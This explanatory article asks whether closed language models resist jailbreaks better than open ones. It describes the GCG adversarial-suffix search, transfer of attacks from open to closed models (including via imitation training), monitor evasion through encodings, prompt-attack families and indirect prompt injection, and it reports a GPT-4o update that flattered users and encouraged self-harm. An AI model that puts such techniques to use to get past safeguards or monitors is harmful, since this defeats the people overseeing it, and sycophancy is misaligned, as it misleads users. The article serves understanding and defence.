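# Are closed AI models more secure than open ones against attacks on their safety filters?

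## Open models, closed models and their safety filters

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to text. Developers try to keep these models from helping people build weapons, break into computers or commit fraud. A safety filter is any mechanism meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input or technique that gets past one. Some developers keep their models on their own servers (closed models), while others let anyone download them (open models). This choice affects which jailbreaks an attacker can use and what the developer can do afterwards. There is disagreement about how much protection keeping a model closed provides.

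### What a download contains

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the artificial neurons in a network act on one another. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors. According to Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a finished model is essentially one configuration of billions of weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

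An open, or open-weight, model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or its hosts, and outsiders can use it only through a service. People often call open models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of their developers withhold the training data and pipeline. This hardly matters for safety filters, because a person needs only the weights to run and change the model. A licence may forbid harmful uses or limit who may download the model, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore.

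The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access to AI models. The closed models on it range from those nobody outside the company can use, through models inside a single app and models that other software can call, to models that customers can fine-tune (train further on their own examples) without holding the weights. A developer can later open a closed model by publishing its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). A developer cannot undo publication, because it cannot take back copies that other people already have.

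The user of a closed model types text and gets text back without seeing what happens in between. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes the hidden part as a procedure that may contain one model or several, with further processing before and after. The user can change the wording of the request and whatever settings the service offers. Someone with the weights can see the probability the model gives every possible next word, read the intermediate values the network computes, and change the weights themselves.

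Running a copy of an open model can be expensive. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This limits who can run and fine-tune these models today, though an attacker can rent the hardware.

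### One request, two routes

Developers rely on two kinds of safety filter, trained refusals and external classifiers. To produce trained refusals, developers train the model to decline harmful requests by rewarding answers that human raters approve of and by showing it attacks paired with the right responses. An external classifier is a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, so it is included when the weights are copied, while the classifier stays on the server where the developer installed it.

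Suppose someone asks a closed model to write a program that steals passwords. They first need an account, and the provider may ask for proof of identity. An input classifier then checks the prompt. If it flags the prompt, the service can block the request or respond more mildly. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's replies, to steer the answer away from harm. A prompt that isn't flagged goes to the model, which may still refuse.

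If the model complies, an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) pairs an input classifier with an output classifier in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that judges the answer together with the question, because an answer in code words can look harmless on its own.

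Even when the whole answer reaches the user, the provider has a record of it. Anthropic summarizes conversations and searches the summaries for patterns that show up only across many exchanges. It can then warn the user or close the account. Anthropic reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). That total includes bans for breaking other rules, such as those on which regions may use the service, so it can't be used to count the jailbreakers the company caught.

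OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar layers of protection for a model with advanced hacking abilities: trained refusals, classifiers, later analysis of use, and stricter limits for accounts the company considers higher risk. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would have to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

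If the same person downloads an open model and asks for the same program, they have no account to lose, and no input classifier reads the prompt unless they install one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think it is worth publishing a classifier alongside the weights for honest users, but anyone who has the model can switch the classifier off with trivial effort. The request then goes straight to the model, which may well still refuse, because its training to refuse is part of the downloaded weights. If it complies, nothing checks the answer and the developer never learns of it.

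So the trained refusal is the only step that remains when a user downloads the model, and the user can remove that too by fine-tuning. Users don't have to do this themselves, because Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled.

Many people use open models through a hosting company, an arrangement that falls between open and closed access. The host knows which models it is serving and, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, could work with the developer on monitoring. However, a user who dislikes the host's filters can still run the model elsewhere.

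### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see only the replies. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute with them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes the ability to fine-tune the model in its definition of white-box access. Some services offer access between the two, for example by revealing some of the model's word probabilities.

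Every open model gives white-box access to everyone. A closed model normally gives outsiders black-box access, plus a little more if the developer sells fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that many attacks consist only of cleverly worded input and work on both kinds of model. Other attacks need the weights. Attackers can use an open model to search automatically for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that make a model comply when added to a request, and the suffixes they find can also work against a closed model.

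A jailbreak that an attacker can reuse is more worrying than one that yields a single forbidden answer. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as questions about making chemical weapons. Researchers use different thresholds for universality. Cunningham and colleagues adopt the "most requests" definition, but their headline result is that no tester obtained answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An attack could fail that stricter test and still work on most harmful requests.

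The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden output or the share of individual attempts that obtain it. The two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 98% over 392 attempts.

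In a published comparison on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, one attack scored 89% and another 31%. For the first attack, the experimenters drew 392 replies per request and had a scoring program pick the most promising one. For the second, they drew only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small version of Llama 2 unaltered harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each. They got at least one compliant reply for 83% of the requests.

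Another model often judges whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A gap of that size between an open and a closed model could therefore result from the judge's errors.

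An attacker can make 392 attempts in private on a downloaded copy of a model. Each attempt on a hosted service leaves a trace, so a provider that watches for repeated attempts may close the account long before the last one.

### What "more secure" can mean

The case for closed models rests on control. Hadley (2026) writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, which sells closed models, says that open ones carry "more risk by definition", as Cybernews reports in *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), denies in *Our position on open-weights models* that he ever sought a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Critics object that closed models get jailbroken too, and question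 what their safeguards achieve. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, says in the Cybernews article that both kinds have vulnerabilities, though he is speaking of security in general. Bengio and colleagues cite a collection of more than 60,000 successful jailbreaks of leading models and find that attackers consistently come up with new ones.

Much of the disagreement over whether closed models are more secure comes from using "secure" in different senses. A closed model's filters may be harder to bypass, bypasses may be easier to detect and fix, or a successful bypass may do less harm. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

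Attack success rates are meant to measure how hard a model is to bypass for an attacker with a given kind of access. Closed models have an advantage in principle because a hosted service has more layers of protection and reveals less to the attacker. Success rates on actual products are needed to measure how much of that advantage is real, since a service with carelessly built classifiers could lose most of it.

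How easily a developer can detect and fix a problem depends on who controls the running copies of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which cannot be rolled back this way. The fault in GPT-4o was not a jailbreak, but a rollback would work equally well against one. Someone must first notice the problem, however, and a jailbreak that looks like ordinary use may go undetected for a long time.

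The harm from a successful jailbreak depends on how useful the model's answer is to the attacker. The best closed models are generally more capable than the best open ones, so jailbreaking them gives an attacker more, other things being equal. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

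Some jailbreaks also make the answers they extract less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, a closed model, its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried them because it suggested that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less. A separate question is how much an answer adds to what closed models and a web search already offer, which Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk.

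### What "unpatchable" can mean

A patch is a change that a developer makes after release to stop a known jailbreak. People who call jailbreaks unpatchable may mean that a developer cannot block a particular technique, that a developer cannot block a whole class of techniques, or that nobody can update the copies of a model already in circulation.

The claim about a single technique is usually the weakest. Once a developer has examples of a jailbreak, it can train the model to refuse them or train a classifier to detect them. OpenAI says it retests Astra against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The fix may also block some legitimate work, but for a closed model it can reach every user.

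Blocking a whole class of attacks is much harder than blocking a single one. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful request into fragments, hide them in harmless-looking text and have the model put the request back together. If a classifier learns to recognise one arrangement of fragments, the attacker will try another. Anthropic responded by changing what the classifier reads, so that it could catch the request when the answer began to reassemble it. This made such attacks rarer but did not rule them out. Bengio and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to the fact that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so defences tend to follow attacks. This does not mean that attackers must always succeed, and a developer can make finding the next variant take more time and resources.

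Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open one cannot fix a jailbreak in copies it has already released, even when it knows how. It can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the correction reaches downstream systems only if the people who run them choose to adopt it. Someone who wants forbidden output has good reason to keep the old version. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual users. Deletion does not stop a determined user who already has a copy or finds one posted elsewhere.

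## Adversarial suffixes and their transfer from open to closed models

Before 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, which took time and ingenuity. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work by searching for adversarial suffixes, which are often meaningless to a human reader. They ran the search on open models, and some of the suffixes also worked on ChatGPT and other closed products.

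Researchers say an attack transfers when it is developed on one model and succeeds against another. They had long known about transfer in image recognition, but its appearance in language models raised a problem for developers who rely on keeping their weights secret, because they can't stop anyone from developing attacks on someone else's model.

### How the search works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Anyone who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to begin its answer with a given phrase by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens.

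Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help and restating the request. Once a model has produced such an opening, it usually goes on to give the help. The researchers did not target one particular set of harmful instructions because the same request can be answered in many ways, and a suffix tuned to a single answer would be useless for other requests. They included the restatement because a suffix could otherwise get the model to agree by changing the subject.

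The program measures its progress with a number called the loss:

L = −log p(target opening | prompt)

The prompt is the harmful request with the suffix attached, and p is the probability that the model's answer starts with the target opening. The loss is close to zero when that opening is almost certain and grows large as it becomes very unlikely.

Suppose the target opening has three tokens. Given the harmful request alone, the model assigns the first token a probability of 0.02, because it would normally start with a refusal. It assigns the second 0.5 and the third 0.8, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole opening is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 4.83. The program then changes one token of the suffix, which raises the probability of the first token to 0.05. The opening now has a probability of 0.02, and the loss falls to 3.91.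 Somebody chatting with the model would notice no difference, since it would still refuse nearly every time, but the program keeps the change because the loss fell. After many such changes, the three probabilities might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The loss is then 0.67, and about half of the model's answers start by agreeing.

A suffix of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 300,000 single-token swaps, and running the model on all of them at every step to find the helpful ones would take far too long. The program first uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each swap would raise or lower the loss. It shortlists the most promising swaps, runs the model on some of them to get their exact losses, and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues call this method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

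Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, because the program has to work backwards through the network from output to input. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this, but users of a closed model cannot, even if the service reveals some word probabilities. They could still try swaps without a gradient to guide them, but each trial would be a query to the provider's servers.

### Why one suffix can serve many requests

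GCG can build a separate suffix for each harmful request or a single suffix for many. To build a single suffix, it adds up the losses for a set of training requests and looks for swaps that lower the total. If one swap would bring the losses on two requests to 1.0 and 5.0, and another would bring them to 2.5 and 2.6, GCG keeps the second because its total is 5.1 rather than 6.0. This discourages suffixes that work very well on one request and badly on the rest. GCG can also add up losses from several models, which favours suffixes that don't depend on the peculiarities of one model.

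Such a suffix is surprising, since a request about explosives has little in common with one about tax fraud. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) looks for the reason inside the network. It builds on an earlier finding that several open models have a "refusal direction", which is the average of the network's internal values on harmful requests minus their average on harmless ones. Adding this difference to the internal values makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful requests less often.

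Let *v* be the refusal direction, *a* the internal values for a harmful request on its own, and *a′* the values for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues define the push of the suffix as

push = *a* · *v* − *a′* · *v*

so a large push means that the suffix has moved the network a long way from its usual state when it refuses. They used GCG to build 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, and tried every suffix on the other requests as well. Suffixes with a larger push tended to work on more of them. It made little difference whether the new request resembled in meaning the one for which GCG had built the suffix. Some suffixes even failed on their own request and worked on others.

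These results suggest that a successful suffix mostly acts on the model's tendency to refuse, not on how it handles a particular topic, which would explain why one suffix can unlock many kinds of harmful answer. However, the study measured correlations in models with at most 13 billion parameters, and some requests resisted most suffixes. Requests that strongly activated the refusal direction before a suffix was added were harder to jailbreak.

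### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues first attacked open models directly. On Vicuna-7B, a small model that its developers had fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests when it built a separate suffix for each. A single suffix built on 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones. On Llama 2, which had more thorough safety training, separate suffixes succeeded on only 56 of 100 requests. A single suffix succeeded on 84 of 100 new ones, compared with 35 for AutoPrompt, an older search method.

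They then tested suffixes from open models on closed ones, using 388 new requests. They built the suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and, in one case, also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open model.

| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request without a suffix | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
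| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

The bottom row of the table, which people usually quote, counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, so it describes an attacker who makes up to four attempts. The fourth suffix is the other three joined together. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the experimenters also looked at eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them succeeded, which makes its 66% hard to compare with the other rates. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, but in the table the rate for GPT-4 is little more than half the rate for GPT-3.5. Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

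A reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at what the user had asked for, even if its instructions were wrong. The experimenters sometimes had to judge for themselves whether an attempt was reasonable. The success rates therefore measure how often the models stopped refusing, not how often an attacker would have got something useful.

The low figure for Claude 2 represents about eight of 388 requests. Claude 1 was much easier to attack, but only with the suffix built partly on Guanaco, so the choice of models used to build the suffix made a large difference. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some requests before they reached the model, although developers who called the model from their own software did not face that filter. The researchers still got Claude 2 to give a harmful answer by combining a suffix with a hand-written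 preliminary exchange.

These figures are from 2023. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and expected their examples to stop working. The study's lasting contribution was to show that an attacker could prepare an automated attack entirely on open models and then use it on closed ones.

### Why a suffix can work on a model it was not built for

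Zou and colleagues noticed that their suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5, and guessed that this was because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model to imitate another's answers, which researchers call distillation, may pass on weaknesses along with abilities. If so, Vicuna was a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and anyone attacking Vicuna was in effect practising on GPT-3.5. They had no direct test of this. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes worked on PaLM-2 as well, and Google presumably did not build PaLM-2 in the same way. Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer may be normal between models that learn from similar text.

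Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested both ideas on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each prompt, and a judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by averaging its ten scores. They counted the jailbreak as a success on a target model if the highest-scoring reply got at least 0.5.

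Angell and colleagues compared two models by feeding both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recording their internal values. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Two models that group the same prompts together score high, even if they differ in size. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure did not depend on what the models refuse.

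The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses.

This correlation could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly by training one open model on another's answers to harmless questions. For example, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model raised the overlap between the two from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. Suffixes built with GCG on the imitating model also transferred better than suffixes built on the same model before the extra training.

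This supports the guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT. It is also a problem for closed models, because a provider has to let customers see answers, and an attacker can train an open model on them. Ordinary questions are enough for this, so a provider that looks for harmful requests might see nothing suspicious until the attacker uses the finished jailbreak. Angell and colleagues conclude that refusals trained into the weights will remain vulnerable to this approach, and they recommend external classifiers. But they used open models as stand-ins for closed ones, and did not have to get past a classifier or account limits. The experiment shows that imitation makes transfer more likely, but it did not measure how well the approach would work on a commercial service.

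### When suffixes fail to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) questioned how reliable transfer was in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They built suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tested them on 13 open models. On three of these, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, adding the suffixes produced no average increase in attack success rate. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models, in either direction.

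The developers of the models that resisted had all used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer and away from ones they reject. Other models in the study had only learned to imitate examples of good answers. Some of these refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as Llama 2, but suffixes quickly overcame their refusals. A model that refuses harmful requests in ordinary use may therefore be much weaker under attack than it looks.

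The disagreement with the 2023 study comes partly from how the two groups counted successes. Meade and colleagues report that the earlier study checked replies for stock refusal phrases, a method that can mistake an irrelevant answer for a harmful one. In one of their own examples, a model agreed at once to a request about shoplifting but then explained how to avoid stealing. Meade and colleagues instead used a classifier called Llama Guard to judge the replies.

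Using the phrase check, Meade and colleagues reproduced the original transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They were cautious about interpreting either result, because OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime and outsiders could not see which filters it used. They also tested only GCG and stopped each search after 24 hours. They did not find the original results wrong or claim that transferable suffixes for the resistant models are impossible, but their results undermine the idea that running the search once will reliably produce a string that jailbreaks every model.

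Success also depends partly on chance. When Meade and colleagues repeated the direct attack on Llama-2-7B, three runs of the same search gave very different results. In the 2023 study, Zou and colleagues found that long searches could make transfer worse. The loss on the practice models kept falling while the success rate on closed models started to drop, because the suffix had begun to fit details of the practice models that other models did not share. An attacker can't detect this from the open models alone, and has to test several suffixes on the real target to find out which work.

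### Transfer to newer models

Attacks other than suffixes can also transfer from open to closed models. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) describes adversarial prompts built on open models to attack systems that generate several candidate answers before choosing one. Prompts that had succeeded on the open models also worked on the closed models GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Gemini 2.5 models. Prompts built on Llama-3.1-8B transferred best. Those built on Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B transferred less well, which *Less Diverse, Less Safe* attributes to these two models being easier to jailbreak, since an attack that only has to beat a weak model may fail against a stronger one.

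The largest recent test of transfer concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that someone else's AI agent will read and follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 open and closed models and succeeded 8,648 times. The participants wrote their attacks by hand and were not trying to extract forbidden information, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety filters, but they do show how well attacks carry over between recent models.

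The organisers published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and had transferred to no closed model. The organisers selected these attacks for release, so the set can't be used to calculate a transfer rate or to conclude that transfer from open to closed models has stopped.

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same attacks succeeded between 25% and 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, some of which were also closed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, at 8.5% of all attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%.

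Attacks on strong models transferred much better than attacks on weak ones. Only 44 of the attacks in the set came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, but they worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Ball and colleagues saw the same pattern with two small open models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder one to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Participants in the competition could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another, which may explain some of the transfer there.

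This pattern limits what an attacker can gain from open models. If the available open models are easy to jailbreak, success on them is little evidence that an attack will work on a well-defended closed one. The open models in the competition were generally among the weaker ones. Attackers could practise better on an open model with stronger refusals, so improving the safety training of open models could inadvertently lead to attacks that transfer further.

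*CounterSteer* (2026) gives some idea of which attacks transfer between models. It tested two unrelated open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and a Qwen model, with prompt injections that people had developed against other models. Without the paper's proposed defence, the attacks succeeded about 7% of the time. Also removing two warnings about injected instructions from the prompt raised this to about 25%. On each model, at least nine in ten of all successes without the defence came from attacks that imitated the format of a conversation, for instance by faking an earlier message from the user. Attacks that disguised their wording to get past a detector almost never transferred. Sixty-two attacks succeeded on both models, compared with about eight expected by chance.

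The difference makes sense because most chat models learn to treat user messages as instructions, so a trick that exploits this can work on many of them. A disguise designed for one detector has no purpose on a model without that detector. In the competition, too, fake messages and fake formatting were among the techniques that transferred best, at around 30%.

### What transfer means for closed models

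Keeping the weights secret makes GCG less effective. The size of this effect is clearest on models that researchers can attack both directly and with transferred suffixes, since comparing GPT-4 with Vicuna mixes up secrecy with the quality of safety training. Meade and colleagues made this comparison on open models. Most of their suffixes raised the attack success rate by about 50 percentage points or less on the model they were built for, and the researchers considered a 20-point gain on a different model substantial. As a rough estimate, an attacker who can't use the target's weights loses more than half of the attack's effect. Hiding Llama 2's weights would make less difference, because the direct attack often failed too.

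The attacker can still practise unobserved on an open model. Someone who has already sorted through hundreds of prompts on a downloaded model may need only a few attempts on the closed one. The four suffixes per request in the 2023 study would hardly stand out by their number, but they are conspicuous strings of nonsense that a provider can screen for. Attacks in ordinary language are harder to spot.

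The developer of a closed model also can't control which open models attackers use to develop their attacks. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that white-box attacks sometimes transfer even between unrelated models, so publishing one model's weights may reduce the safety of all models. How well attacks transfer depends heavily on the closed model. The attacks on Qwen in the competition were useless against Claude Opus 4.5 but fairly effective against weaker models, some of them closed. All the closed models had secret weights, so secrecy can't explain why some resisted the attacks better than others. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each company trains its models.

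The evidence is mixed on whether closed models are most at risk when their developer also publishes a closely related open model. Suffixes built on the smaller Vicuna nearly always worked on larger versions, but those built on one size of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the other. Similar internal representations make transfer more likely, but strong refusal training can apparently still prevent it.

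Developers of closed models can also run the same searches on open models, collect the suffixes that transfer, and train their own models to refuse prompts that contain them. Zou and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2023, but they doubted whether it would withstand slightly different attacks or preserve the model's other abilities.

Only attacks made through a model's input can transfer from open models to closed ones. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on an open model can try it on a closed one, but changing the open model's weights to remove its refusals has no effect on the closed model running on the developer's servers.

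## Attacks that need only prompts, and how models compare in tests

A GCG search needs the weights of some model, even if the attacker then uses the suffix on another. Many jailbreaks don't need weights. People write the prompts in ordinary language, or have a program write them, and read the replies to see whether they work. Anyone who can send messages to a model can try this, whether the model is open or closed. Testers can compare the two kinds of model by giving them the same prompts, but most published comparisons vary several things at once.

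### Why trained refusals fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 by chat alone, without access to the weights or training data, and chose not to change the system prompt or earlier messages.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model learns to predict text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt in which they conflict. One technique tells the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and is then less likely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text. GCG uses a suffix to produce the same kind of opening,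 whereas here the attacker asks for it directly.

To test whether the opening caused the harmful answers, the researchers replaced it with a neutral greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving them. Another technique restricted the wording of the answer to rule out the usual refusals. When the researchers reversed the restrictions, the prompt no longer produced a forbidden answer to any request in the set.

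Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of training. A large model learns many abilities, such as reading codes, from an enormous variety of text. Its safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them presumably in plain language. Wei and colleagues found that models refused requests in plain English but answered them when they were written in a standard computer encoding. The models understood the encoded requests, but their safety training did not carry over to them. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could only infer that the safety training included few encoded requests.

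The researchers tested their attacks on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and the best attacks on another 317 that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 and Claude both refused all 317 when asked plainly. Attacks based on the two causes succeeded on all 32 of the companies' requests and on over 96% of the requests overall. These models are now obsolete, and a reply counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was wrong. Still, the result showed that a model could fail on requests its developer had used to improve it.

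A developer can fill a gap in coverage once it knows about it, for instance by training the model on encoded requests. Competing objectives are harder to remove, because a useful model has to follow instructions, and giving refusal more weight will probably make it refuse more harmless requests too. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would still have competing objectives, and that their gaps in coverage could grow unless safety training expanded as well.

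Later evidence also suggests that more capable models are not automatically safer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute adds that capability can even help an attacker, who can get past the program monitoring a model by using a language or encoding that the model understands but the monitor does not. Wei and colleagues had recommended making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect for much the same reason.

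The two causes remain a hypothesis, though a prominent one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers still don't understand well why particular jailbreaks work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers some support for the second cause by showing that combined techniques can get through even when a model resists each one alone. This makes sense if safety training covered each technique but not the combination. Covering every combination would be a large job because 60 techniques make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three.

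### The main kinds of prompt attack

In role-play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who would not refuse. This relies mainly on competing objectives, since the model has to break an instruction to decline. After a refusal, an attacker can also present the same request as research or fiction.

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. No single message has to look alarming, and each answer makes the next request seem like a natural continuation.

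Rewording changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. The attacker might use a synonym, another language or a code, hoping that the model's safety training didn't cover the new form.

Attackers can automate any of these methods with a program that varies the wording or the mix of techniques, sends each version to the model and keeps whatever works. Once someone has written the program, using it takes little skill.

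An attack's success seems to depend more on the model than on which of these methods the attacker uses. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at the technology company Cisco tried five families of conversational attack on eight open models. Each family succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases against Mistral Large 2, but in 36% to 43% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Cisco found the same pattern in a later test of closed models, where each family's success rate was at least 79 percentage points higher on the most vulnerable model than on the least vulnerable.

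### FAR.AI's test of four closed models

Developers mostly test their safeguards in private and against their own standards, as Hadley points out, so their results are hard to compare across companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran the same attacks on four leading closed models in the week of 13 July 2026 and published the results as the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. For each model, it tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. The harmful requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain.

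| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from random search | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks with expert guidance | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and about 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, the shares rose to 77% and 46%. The dollar figures in the table are therefore for an attacker who has little expertise and relies on the software. They also leave out the time an attacker without FAR.AI's software would need to build a substitute. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated cost on Grok 4.5 was lower, at $24.

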